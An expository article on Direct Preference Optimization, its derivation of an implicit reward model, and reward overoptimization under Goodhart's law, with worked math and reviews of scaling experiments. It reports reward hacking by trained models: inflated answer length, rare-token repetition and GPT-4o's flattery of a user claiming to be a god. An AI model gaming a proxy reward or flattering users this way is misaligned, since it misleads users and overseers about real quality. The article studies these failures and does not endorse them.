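# The "language model is secretly a reward model" reparameterization and Goodhart's law

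## Reward models, Goodhart's law and the question DPO raised

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for adjusting a language model so that people prefer its answers. In its standard form, developers first train a separate network, the reward model, to predict which of two answers a person would choose. They then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to give answers that score well. The reward model only approximates human judgment, so pushing its score too high can make the answers worse, which is a case of Goodhart's law. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) removed the separate reward model. Its method, DPO, trains the language model on the human comparisons with a single classification loss. The paper's subtitle, "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model", describes the result. If that is right, DPO may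 have moved the Goodhart problem into the language model instead of eliminating it.

### From comparisons to a score

RLHF uses preference pairs, each made up of two answers to the same prompt and a label for the one a person preferred. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, give an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many language models. A user asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma". Another names Cyril Ramaphosa and advises checking a recent source, and the user prefers that answer. Developers collect these comparisons because people find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one.

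To get from choices to scores, RLHF usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that every answer y to a prompt x has a hidden score r(x, y), and that the chance of preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here σ is the logistic function. An answer has a 50% chance of being preferred when the two scores are equal, 73% when it leads by one point, and 95% when it leads by three. Adding ten points to the score of every answer to a prompt changes none of these chances, so comparisons cannot determine the absolute level of a score.

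Developers usually build the reward model out of a pretrained language model. They remove the last layer, which outputs words, and attach one that outputs a single number. Training then minimizes, on average over the preference pairs,

−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)),

where y_w is the preferred answer and y_l the other one. A pair that the network ranks correctly by two points adds 0.13 to this loss, and a pair that it ranks wrongly by two points adds 2.13. In statistical terms this is logistic regression on score differences. The loss contains only answers that appear in the pairs. For any other answer, the score is whatever the network happens to extrapolate.

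### The penalty for leaving the reference model

The second stage trains the policy, which is the language model seen as a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. It begins as a copy of a fixed reference model, normally the language model after it has learned to imitate good answers written by people. Reinforcement learning then runs a loop: sample an answer from the current policy, score it with the reward model, and shift the policy toward answers that scored well. The quantity to maximize is

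E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The first term is the expected reward of answers drawn from the policy π. The second is the KL divergence from the reference model π_ref, which measures how far the policy's distribution has moved. It is the average of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over the policy's answers, and it is zero when the two distributions agree. If the policy always gives one answer to which the reference model assigned a probability of one in a thousand, the divergence is log 1000, or about 6.9 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The weight β sets how strongly the divergence is penalized, so a smaller β lets the policy move further.

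In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) wrote that the penalty helps prevent the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and keeps its answers close to those the reward model was trained on. Their experiment also shows how useful an imperfect reward model can be. They trained policies to summarize Reddit posts, and human judges preferred the summaries of a policy with 1.3 billion parameters to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger trained only by imitation.

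### Goodhart's law and the two sources of error

The reward model's score is a proxy reward that stands in for the true reward, the quality people want. Charles Goodhart, a British economist writing about monetary policy in 1975, observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once people use them for control. The common version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

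Overoptimization is the stage of training at which further optimization of the proxy reward lowers the true reward. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) defines it in nearly the same terms and calls it an extreme form of Goodhart's law. It is extreme because the true reward falls. In a milder case, the proxy reward might rise three points while the true reward rises one, so the proxy overstates the gain but more training still helps.

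Overoptimization also differs from overfitting, as Lambert explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task, judged by the same measure. An overoptimized policy gets better at earning the proxy reward, even on new prompts, but the proxy reward is the wrong target. Lambert's examples include long, confident answers that are no more helpful than short ones, and the repetition of rare tokens (fragments of words) that raise the score because of some quirk in the reward model's training.

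A proxy can be wrong even about answers in its training data, because some of the labels are wrong. Some of these errors are noise. Stiennon and colleagues gave their labelers detailed instructions and stayed in constant touch with them, yet the labelers agreed with the researchers on only 77% of comparisons. The researchers agreed with one another on 73%. Noise tends to average out as pairs accumulate, but bias does not. If labelers consistently reward flattery, more data from them teaches the reward model to match that preference more closely. After an update in April 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4o told a user who claimed to be a god that this was "incredibly powerful". Lambert discusses this case and notes that preference data which overweights supportiveness can reinforce such behavior.

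The other source of error is that the preference data doesn't cover every kind of answer. Suppose the longer answer is the better one in every preference pair. A reward model can fit all of these correct labels by learning to score longer answers higher. It will then keep raising the score for answers far longer than any in the data, where extra length no longer helps. This error does little harm until the policy starts giving such answers, but reinforcement learning moves the policy toward them because the reward model scores them highly.

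Keeping the policy near the reference model, or collecting new labels on its current answers, helps against errors of extrapolation. Staying near the reference model also limits the damage a biased label can do, but it does not correct the label.

### Measuring the rise and fall

The standard measurement of overoptimization comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, and predates DPO by several months. Tracking true quality throughout training would have required an enormous number of human judgments, so they replaced the human with a fixed "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters from OpenAI's InstructGPT project and defined its score as true quality. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer with the higher gold score as preferred. They trained proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion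 parameters on 90% of these pairs. They then optimized a policy against a proxy and recorded the gold model's scores for the resulting answers.

The labels in this design agree with the truth by construction, so there is no label error. The remaining error comes from what a proxy of limited size fails to learn from limited data, especially about unfamiliar answers. Gao and colleagues stated that their setup did not cover the mismatch between labels and what people intend, which is another source of overoptimization.

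They applied the pressure in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, they left the policy unchanged, generated n answers and kept the one with the highest proxy score. The KL divergence of this procedure has an exact formula, log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives about 6 nats for 1,000 answers. They also used reinforcement learning with proximal policy optimization (PPO), the usual algorithm for RLHF, and set the KL penalty to zero in nearly all runs so that the policy could drift.

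Under both methods the gold score first rose and later fell while the proxy score went on rising. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and the initial gold score set to zero, two simple curves fitted the gold scores well:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β are fitted to each experiment, and this β is unrelated to the penalty weight. Roughly, α describes how fast quality improves at first and β how strongly it later declines. Under best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), and the whole gain is gone at twice that distance. Under reinforcement learning, the score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), and the gain is gone at about 2.7 times that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve from data up to n = 1,000, and it held when they checked it at n = 60,000, a KL divergence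 of about 10 nats. They trust the reinforcement-learning curve less near the starting point, where its slope is infinite.

Independent, normally distributed noise in a proxy can explain why quality rises more slowly than the proxy score, but not why quality eventually falls. If the proxy equals the true reward X plus such noise Z, selecting for a high proxy score partly selects for high noise, and each point gained on the proxy adds only Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)) points of true reward. With equal variances that is half a point, so quality would keep rising under this model. Gao and colleagues concluded that something else caused the decline. They expected it to be mainly extrapolation, in which training moves the policy's answers outside the region covered by the proxy's training data. They inferred this from the shape of the curves and did not test it separately.

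Results improved smoothly as reward models grew. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could hold α constant across all reward-model sizes, while β shrank as the models grew, so a larger reward model mostly delayed and softened the decline. More data also helped, though less regularly. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of any size barely beat chance. Quadrupling the data clearly improved results, but training on the same data four times made no difference. Policy size mattered surprisingly little. Policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their peak gold scores at almost the same KL divergence.

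DPO's loss has the KL penalty weight β built in, so a result from Gao and colleagues bears directly on it. When they added a KL penalty, the gold score for a given distance from the initial policy did not improve, and the penalty acted like early stopping. The result comes from a single setup, and they warned that it could be sensitive to the training settings, but it suggests treating the penalty as a limit on how far the policy moves, not as a correction to the direction.

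These were GPT-3 models, and the proxies were small by later standards. In September 2026, Aouad and colleagues returned to the design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. They wanted a scaling law for data, which the 2022 experiments had not produced. For each proxy they found the best gold score attainable by best-of-n, and this peak grew in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. This growth is very slow, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) only from about 2.5 to 3.6. A plain log M fitted their data almost as well, so the slowness is better established than the exact formula. When they drew labels at random from the Bradley–Terry model, which reversed 33.6% of the 300,000 preferences, the same trend appeared with somewhat more scatter. Neither study put a systematic bias into the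 labels.

### What DPO left open

All of these measurements need a fixed reward model to optimize against, which DPO doesn't have. Rafailov and colleagues reported that DPO matched or beat PPO-based RLHF on sentiment control, summarization and dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. They did not claim that it escaped Goodhart's law, and they listed as an open question how reward overoptimization appears when a policy is trained directly on preferences. In their dialogue experiment, GPT-4 compared DPO's answers with the preferred answers in the dataset, and DPO's win rate fell slightly during training. They wondered whether this was an instance of overoptimization.

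In a forum discussion of *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research organization FAR.AI, one commenter suggested that DPO should completely resolve the worry about policies exploiting a fragile reward model, since it never optimizes against one. Adam Gleave, an AI safety researcher, doubted this. DPO is derived from the same objective as RLHF, reward minus a KL penalty, so he expected the resulting policy to have similar incentives. His hunch was that DPO had turned reward hacking (scoring well on the proxy without doing what people wanted) from an explicit problem into an implicit one without eliminating it. He said he was not confident, and proposed a study like Gao and colleagues'. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found a similar deterioration under DPO and related methods.

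Gleave's argument from the shared objective is incomplete. In two-stage RLHF, the reward model scores new answers as the policy produces them. If the reward model extrapolates badly and gives a bad answer a high score, training makes that answer more likely. DPO trains on a fixed set of answers and never scores a new one. Biased labels can still harm the policy, because DPO learns from the same labels, but an error about unlabeled answers would have to enter some other way. One place to look is the step in the derivation that turns a policy into a reward model.

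## How the DPO derivation turns a policy into a reward model

For every reward function, the penalized objective of RLHF has one best policy, which a short formula gives exactly. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the formula to give the reward for which a given policy is best. DPO trains the policy by fitting this reward to the preference pairs.

### The best policy for a given reward

Take a single prompt x and a reward r. The second stage of RLHF looks for the policy π that maximizes

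E[r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))],

where the average runs over answers y drawn from π. This is expected reward minus β times the KL divergence, with the divergence written out. Dividing by −β turns the maximization into a minimization. Since r/β equals log e^(r/β), the reward can then move into the denominator, which leaves

E[log(π(y | x) / (π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β)))].

This looks like the KL divergence between π and the expression in the denominator. But that expression is not a probability distribution, because its values over all answers do not add up to one. They add up to

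Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β).

Dividing by Z(x) gives a proper distribution π*, and the quantity to minimize becomes KL(π ‖ π*) − log Z(x). The policy has no influence on Z(x), so only the divergence matters. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The best policy is therefore π* itself:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

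The optimal policy's probability for each answer is the reference model's probability multiplied by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's score, then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. If one answer scores a point higher than another, the odds shift in its favor by a factor of e^(1/β), which is about 2.7 at β = 1 and 22,000 at β = 0.1, the default in Rafailov and colleagues' experiments. An answer with zero probability under the reference model stays at zero, however high its score.

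The formula is older than DPO, and Rafailov and colleagues credit it to earlier work in reinforcement learning. It is hard to use directly because Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 strings of 100 tokens. Two-stage RLHF avoids the sum by sampling answers and gradually adjusting the policy.

### From the policy back to a reward

Taking logarithms of the formula and solving for the reward gives

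r(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x).

The first term is the implicit reward. It is positive for answers that the policy makes more likely than the reference model does, and negative for those it makes less likely. The second term contains the intractable sum, but it is the same for every answer to the prompt. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two scores, so the second term cancels:

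P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(β log(π*(y₁ | x) / π_ref(y₁ | x)) − β log(π*(y₂ | x) / π_ref(y₂ | x))).

This expresses the chance of a human choice entirely through the probabilities of two language models. The optimal policy π* is still unknown, so DPO puts a trainable policy π_θ in its place and looks for the parameters that make the observed labels most likely. The resulting loss, averaged over preference pairs, is

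L = −E[log σ(β log(π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − β log(π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)))].

It is the loss that trains an ordinary reward model, with the implicit reward in place of the network's score.

To illustrate training with invented numbers, suppose β is 0.1 and the reference model gives the preferred answer a log-probability of −50 and the other answer −48. The policy starts out equal to the reference model, so both implicit rewards are zero and the loss is log 2, or 0.69. Later in training, the policy gives the two answers log-probabilities of −45 and −53. Their implicit rewards are now 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 and 0.1 × (−5) = −0.5, and the loss has fallen to 0.31.

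The gradient of the loss is

∇L = −β E[w · (∇ log π_θ(y_w | x) − ∇ log π_θ(y_l | x))], with w = σ(r̂(x, y_l) − r̂(x, y_w)),

where r̂ is the implicit reward. Each update pushes the preferred answer's probability up and the other's down, with a weight w that depends on how badly the implicit reward ranks the pair. The weight is 0.5 at the start. It drops to 0.27 once the preferred answer leads by a point and rises to 0.73 if it trails by a point. Rafailov and colleagues report that the language model can degenerate without this weighting. For a correctly ranked pair the weight shrinks but never reaches zero.

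The weight β has the same role in DPO as in the penalized objective, but DPO and reinforcement learning apply it differently. Reinforcement learning measures the KL penalty on answers the policy has just sampled, as Lambert notes in *Lecture 6* of a course on RLHF. In DPO, β only scales the log-ratios of answers in the dataset.

### Rewards that preferences cannot tell apart

Comparisons do not determine the absolute level of a score, so many rewards fit the same preferences. Rafailov and colleagues call two rewards equivalent if their difference depends only on the prompt, so that r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + f(x). Equivalent rewards also have the same optimal policy, because adding f(x) multiplies every term π_ref · e^(r/β) by the same factor, which cancels when the terms are divided by their sum.

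Theorem 1 of the DPO paper states that if β is positive and the reference model gives every answer nonzero probability, every class of equivalent rewards contains one of the form β log(π / π_ref) for some policy π. The proof starts with any reward in the class, finds its optimal policy with the formula, and subtracts β log Z(x) from the reward. The result is β log(π / π_ref) for that optimal policy, and it is still in the class because the subtracted term depends only on the prompt.

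A further proposition shows that each class contains exactly one such reward. If two policies π and π′ had log-ratio rewards in the same class, the rewards would differ by some f(x), so π′ = π · e^(f(x)/β). Each policy's probabilities sum to one over all answers, so f(x) must be zero.

For a fixed reference model and a fixed β, policies and classes of equivalent rewards match one to one. A reward written as a log-ratio can therefore represent any Bradley–Terry preferences. The log-ratio form only fixes the arbitrary level of the scores for each prompt, by setting Z(x) = 1. Because that level is arbitrary, implicit rewards are useful for comparing answers to the same prompt but not answers to different prompts.

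Rewards that differ only by an offset that depends on the prompt have the same optimal policy, but some are harder to optimize by reinforcement learning than others. Rafailov and colleagues point out that a badly chosen offset can make the gradient estimates very noisy. PPO implementations counter this with a learned baseline, which DPO does not need.

Multiplying a reward by a constant, unlike adding one, changes the optimal policy. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues note in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) that multiplying the reward by c at fixed β has the same effect as dividing β by c. Two reward models can therefore rank every pair of answers identically and still lead to different policies. Under the Bradley–Terry model, information about the reward's scale comes from how often people disagree.

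### Every policy is optimal for some reward

The correspondence holds however the policy was produced. Any policy π that gives zero probability to every answer the reference model rules out has an implicit reward, defined as r̂ = β log(π / π_ref). Multiplying the reference probabilities by e^(r̂/β) gives π_ref · (π / π_ref), which is π. This already sums to one, so π is the penalized optimum of its own implicit reward. Lamparth and colleagues restate this as a lemma to extend their analysis of reward-model biases to DPO. They add that if π was the optimum of some explicit reward, the implicit reward equals that reward up to a shift that depends only on the prompt.

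The argument does not use preference data, so practically every language model is "secretly a reward model", whether or not its implicit reward is right. The reference model is the optimum of a reward that is zero everywhere, and a model fine-tuned to insult its users is the optimum of a reward that scores insults highly. The same policy also has a different implicit reward for each choice of β and reference model.

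DPO's implicit reward gets its content from the loss, which fits it to the preference labels. In this sense, Lambert writes in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a chapter of the RLHF textbook, that DPO is "learning a reward model at its core". The quality of that reward depends on the labels and the fit, as it does for a separate reward model.

The lemma changes what optimization pressure means. In two-stage RLHF, the reward model stays fixed while the policy moves toward the optimum for that reward model, and a developer can stop partway. In DPO, the policy is exactly optimal for its implicit reward at every step of training, so training longer changes both together. An unlabeled answer can have a high implicit reward only if the policy already makes it much more likely than the reference model does. This can happen because the same network parameters determine the probabilities of all answers,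 so an update on labeled answers also shifts the probabilities of unlabeled ones.

### When ideal DPO and ideal RLHF agree

Theorem 1 concerns which rewards a policy can express. Two-stage RLHF and DPO may still arrive at different policies, or at the wrong policy for the reward behind the labels, unless five conditions hold: the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, the models can represent the reward and its optimal policy, coverage is adequate, data is unlimited, and optimization is exact. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) proves that under these conditions both methods reach the best attainable value of the penalized objective.

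**Bradley–Terry labels.** The Bradley–Terry model assumes that each answer has a single score. No set of scores can describe a group that on the whole prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) accept the common criticism that this assumption is unreasonable when a dataset pools many raters, though they use it for most of their analysis. Violating the assumption does not by itself make DPO and RLHF give different results, because both fit scores with the same logistic loss. If the other conditions hold, they arrive at the same inaccurate scores.

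The proof of Theorem 1 treats the probability of each answer as freely adjustable, but a real network is more constrained. Swamy and colleagues show that RLHF and DPO still reach the same solutions under exact optimization if the reward models and policies cover the same set of reward functions and the set of policies contains the optimum. Developers do not always match the reward model to the policy. Shi and colleagues, for example, cite a system with a 6-billion-parameter reward model and a 175-billion-parameter policy. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* gives a case where the policy cannot represent the optimum and DPO lowers the expected true reward, even with unlimited Bradley–Terry labels and an exactly minimized loss.

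**Coverage.** Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, distinguish two versions of this condition. Global coverage requires the ratio π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) to be at most some constant C for every possible policy and every answer. It holds, for instance, if the reference model gives each answer a probability of at least 1/C. Local coverage requires such a limit only for policies within a given KL divergence of the reference model. They prove that DPO needs global coverage to guarantee the optimal policy, while local coverage is enough for RLHF with online sampling, which measures and controls the divergence during training. Their analysis assumes that the pairs come from the reference model, but in practice they often do not. For their dialogue experiment, Rafailov and colleagues used answers from an unidentified language model and built a reference model by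 fine-tuning a different model on the preferred answers.

**Unlimited data.** The loss recovers a one-point reward difference between two responses only if about 73% of the labels on that pair favor the higher-reward response. Real datasets usually contain one label per pair, so the best-fitting implicit reward can grow without limit. The result of Swamy and colleagues holds for a dataset of any size, but when data is scarce or coverage is poor, many solutions fit equally well, and the two methods may reach different ones.

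**Exact optimization.** Reinforcement learning may stop well short of the optimum. In Rafailov and colleagues' sentiment experiment, GPT-2-large completed film reviews and a classifier served as the true reward. DPO achieved more reward than PPO at every KL divergence, even when PPO used the classifier itself as its reward. An exact optimizer of the true reward would have done at least as well as DPO at the same divergence, so PPO must have fallen short of the optimum.

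### A constructed example: a faulty proxy under both methods

In this constructed example, a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, to which the reference model gives probabilities of 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01. Their true rewards are 0, 1 and −2, so B is the best and C is the worst. C might be a confident fabrication that impresses labelers. Labelers' preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, but with a faulty proxy reward of 0, 1 and 2. They therefore prefer B to A 73% of the time, C to B 73% of the time, and C to A 88% of the time.

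In ideal two-stage RLHF, the reward model recovers the proxy scores up to a constant, and the formula for the best policy then gives the probability of each response. At β = 1 the reweighted probabilities are 0.60 for A, 0.39 × e = 1.060 for B, and 0.01 × e² = 0.074 for C. Dividing by their sum, 1.734, gives probabilities of 0.346, 0.611 and 0.043, and an expected true reward of about 0.53.

For ideal DPO, let d be C's lead over A in implicit reward. The average loss on this pair is −0.88 log σ(d) − 0.12 log σ(−d), which is smallest where σ(d) = 0.88, at d = 2. Likewise, the best lead is 1 for B over A and 1 for C over B. One policy can satisfy all three. At β = 1, B's lead over A requires π(B) / π(A) = (0.39 / 0.60) × e = 1.767, and C's lead over A requires π(C) / π(A) = (0.01 / 0.60) × e² = 0.123. Since the probabilities sum to one, π(A) is 1 / 2.890 = 0.346, which gives the same policy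 as RLHF.

The two calculations agree at every β, so each row below describes both methods.

| β | A | B | C | Expected proxy reward | Expected true reward | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.600 | 0.390 | 0.010 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.472 | 0.506 | 0.021 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.346 | 0.611 | 0.043 | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 0.149 | 0.715 | 0.136 | 0.99 | 0.44 | 0.58 |
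| 0.25 | 0.012 | 0.412 | 0.577 | 1.56 | −0.74 | 2.31 |

As β falls, the proxy reward keeps rising, while the true reward peaks at about 0.54 near β = 0.8 and then collapses. When the penalty is strong, probability shifts mostly from A to B, which is a real improvement. C starts with so little probability that it hardly matters until the penalty is weak, but at β = 0.1 it has 99.8% of the probability. Each row is a separate, fully trained policy, so the decline comes from a weaker penalty, not longer training. Under these ideal conditions, DPO shows exactly the same Goodhart effect as two-stage RLHF.

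A standard accuracy test would give little warning. When the reference model produces two different answers, they are A and B 96% of the time, and the proxy ranks that pair correctly. The test would also miss a change of scale. Doubling all the proxy scores preserves every ranking, but at β = 1 it produces the policy in the β = 0.5 row and lowers the true reward from 0.53 to 0.44.

In *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that the two methods are equivalent only if the optimal RLHF policy gives the preferred answer in each pair a higher probability than the other. The example doesn't meet this condition at β = 1. Labelers usually prefer C to A, but the optimal policy gives A a probability of 0.346 and C only 0.043 because the reference model heavily favors A. The condition also fails at β = 2 and β = 0.5, yet DPO still matches RLHF in all three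 cases.

Yang and colleagues concede in an appendix that the algebra of the derivation holds without their condition. To prove that the objectives still diverge, they widen the gap between the two answers beyond its optimal value and find that the DPO loss falls. The loss falls only if every label on the pair favors the same answer. When 12% of the labels favor A, widening the gap beyond two points raises the loss. They are right that DPO can reduce its loss while the policy still favors the answer people like less, but as they acknowledge, the optimal RLHF policy can also favor that answer.

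The agreement in the table depends on having labels for C. When pairs come from the reference model, only about 2% of them include C, and a small dataset might contain none. The labels would then determine the ratio of B to A but not the probability of C. In two-stage RLHF, that probability would depend on how the reward model extrapolates, and in DPO on how the language model does. The derivation doesn't guarantee that the two extrapolations agree.

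## Summarization experiments: quality rises and then falls without a reward model

The three-answer example fixed the true rewards and assumed exact optimization. Neither condition holds in real training, so we need an experiment to find out whether DPO's answers also get better and then worse. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), by Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, reports an experiment on summarizing Reddit posts in which quality rose and then fell. The cause of the fall is harder to establish, because DPO produces no separate reward score to compare with quality.

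### The training runs

The researchers used three models from the open Pythia family, with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They first trained each model to write summaries by imitation, which produced its reference model. They then trained it for one epoch (a single pass) on 92,000 preference pairs from TL;DR, the dataset of Stiennon and colleagues. They tested each model with three losses and seven values of β, for a total of 63 combinations.

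All three losses depend only on the margin z, the implicit reward of the preferred summary minus that of the other one. DPO uses −log σ(z), SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration) uses max(0, 1 − z), and IPO (identity preference optimization) uses (z − 1)². When z = 3, DPO's loss is 0.05 and still falls a little if z grows. SLiC's loss is zero, so the pair no longer affects training. IPO's loss is 4, and training reduces z toward 1.

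To measure quality, the researchers sampled summaries for 256 held-out posts and had GPT-4 Turbo compare each with the dataset's human-written summary, showing the two in random order. The win rate is the share of comparisons that the sampled summary won. With 256 comparisons, its standard error is about three percentage points, so the evidence comes from the pattern across many runs rather than from any single run.

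### A hump in the win rate

Under all three losses, the win rate rose with the KL divergence from the reference model up to a point and then declined. Within single runs with the looser penalties, the win rate was highest after about 25% of the epoch and then fell while the KL divergence kept growing. At the batch size of 128, that is only about 180 updates, and the learning rate was still warming up during the first 150. The researchers evaluated only a few checkpoints per run, so the true peak may be somewhat earlier or later.

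The smallest model did worst. At the same β, it moved much further from its reference model than the larger models did, and it began to deteriorate almost at once. The 6.9-billion-parameter model was less prone to overoptimization. Gao and colleagues had found that a larger reward model softened the decline, while the size of the policy hardly mattered. In DPO, one network is both the policy and the reward model, so we would expect a larger network to help, given their result for reward models.

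IPO overoptimized less than DPO and SLiC and ended at lower KL divergences for the same β. The 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with IPO showed little or no decline in quality, which is consistent with IPO's loss penalizing overly wide margins.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues then fitted their win rates with the formula that Gao and colleagues had found for gold scores in reinforcement learning. It had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in the square root of the KL divergence, which Gao and colleagues had found for best-of-n sampling, fitted about as well. The results support a rise and then a fall in win rate, but they don't show which formula describes it.

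The researchers saw similar trends with DPO and SLiC when they trained Gemma 2 2B, a newer model from Google, on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue. A year later, *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) described the same problem, in which policies drift from the reference model and get worse as training progresses, and proposed reweighting the loss to counter it.

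### Looking for the proxy

In two-stage RLHF, overoptimization means that the proxy score keeps rising while quality falls. For DPO, the obvious substitute for the proxy score is the implicit reward averaged over the policy's own answers, which by definition equals β times the KL divergence. Within one run, plotting quality against KL divergence is therefore equivalent to plotting it against the proxy score.

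This also makes the rise in the proxy uninformative, since a policy that drifted into gibberish would earn a rising average too.

Averaging the log-ratio over the preferred summaries in the dataset doesn't help either. The reference model has usually learned by imitating such summaries, so this average is roughly minus the KL divergence in the other direction, −KL(π_ref ‖ π), and it falls whenever the policy moves away from the reference model. In the experiments, the win rate first improved as this average fell, then dropped once it had fallen far enough. A falling implicit reward for preferred answers is therefore not in itself a sign of failure.

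A more informative proxy has to use the labels. Two candidates are the DPO loss on held-out pairs and implicit-reward accuracy, the share of pairs in which the preferred answer has the higher implicit reward. This accuracy corresponds to the usual test of a separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues compared both candidates with the win rate. Under DPO and SLiC, accuracy had little or no correlation with the quality of the summaries. Under IPO the correlation was weakly positive, but only because larger models did better on both measures, and it disappeared among models of the same size. The loss predicted summary quality no better than accuracy did.

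One reason is that implicit-reward accuracy measures a change from the reference model, while users see answers drawn from the policy. Suppose the reference model gives the preferred answer a log-probability of −50 and the other −48, and training moves these to −49.5 and −48.5. The implicit reward now ranks the pair correctly, but the policy is still 2.7 times as likely to give the other answer as the preferred one.

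In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) measured ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which the policy gives the preferred answer the higher probability. They prove that DPO corrects a wrongly ranked pair only when the loss on that pair falls below −log σ(βc), where c is the reference model's log-probability for the worse answer minus that for the better one. With β = 0.1, the threshold is 0.60 when c = 2, not far below the starting loss of 0.69, but 0.05 when c = 30. When they trained Pythia 2.8B on the Anthropic dialogue data, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the wrongly ranked training pairs by the time validation loss reached its minimum.

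They do not recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality, and the optimal policy need not score perfectly on it. Both kinds of accuracy are also limited to answers already in the dataset, so the policy can rank a pair of those answers correctly and still give a third answer that is worse than either.

### Goodhart's law or overfitting

A win rate that peaks and then declines during training could be ordinary overfitting. Memorizing pairs through repetition is an unlikely cause, because the win rate peaked after a quarter of an epoch, before training had used any preference pair twice. But the policy could still have overfit, since a model can fit noise even in a single pass.

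The loss on held-out pairs can separate the two explanations. If the policy is overfitting, that loss should start rising at about the time the win rate starts falling, but if the policy is overoptimizing a proxy, the loss should keep falling even as the win rate drops. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues compared loss with win rate, but they pooled checkpoints from many runs, so their comparison does not show the order of events within a single run.

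Chen and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B with DPO in a single run, for one epoch on the dialogue data, and had GPT-4 judge 500 answers at successive checkpoints. Ranking accuracy and win rate rose together while the policy's weights were close to those of the reference model. Further away, the win rate fell while accuracy kept rising and the test loss was still declining. The answers got worse even though their prompts came from the training set.

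This rise and fall in quality is the pattern that Goodhart's law predicts. Ordinary overfitting also occurred, but later, when the validation loss in five-epoch runs reached a minimum and began to rise. Stopping training when the validation loss stopped improving would therefore have guarded against overfitting, but not against the earlier decline in quality.

Chen and colleagues suspect that pushing the margins too far damages abilities the model acquired in pretraining. In a second experiment, they multiplied the reference model's term in the DPO loss by factors from 0 to 2. Accuracy and win rate moved together more closely when the reference model had more influence, which fits their explanation but doesn't test it directly.

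The evidence has a gap because people labeled the pairs but GPT-4 judged the answers. If GPT-4's preferences differ from the labelers', a policy could come to satisfy the labelers better and still lose more comparisons. Gao and colleagues avoided this by using one gold model both to label the pairs and to score the results. Using the same design for DPO, and recording the held-out loss and gold score at every checkpoint, would give a cleaner test.

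Even with a perfect judge, a lower DPO loss need not mean a higher win rate. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) constructs one policy with a loss of 0.51 that wins 54% of comparisons with the original model, and another with a loss of 0.78 that wins 67%. The losses are computed on answers sampled from the current model, so an outdated dataset does not explain the mismatch. Part of the mismatch is intended. A policy that always gave the best answer would win most often, but its implicit reward would imply far more certainty than the labelers showed, and the DPO loss penalizes that. The mismatch alone therefore does not prove overoptimization. The drop in win rate as training continued in Chen and colleagues' experiment is stronger evidence.

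### Length as an exploited feature

Answer length is one example of the proxy diverging from the target. In TL;DR, the preferred summaries average 37.9 tokens and the others 35.2, a difference of 8%. In the Anthropic dialogue data, the difference is 5%. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia 2.8B with DPO on each dataset and sampled 256 answers from each policy. On average, the answers were about twice as long as those in the data, and many were longer than almost anything the labelers had seen. Smaller values of β gave longer answers.

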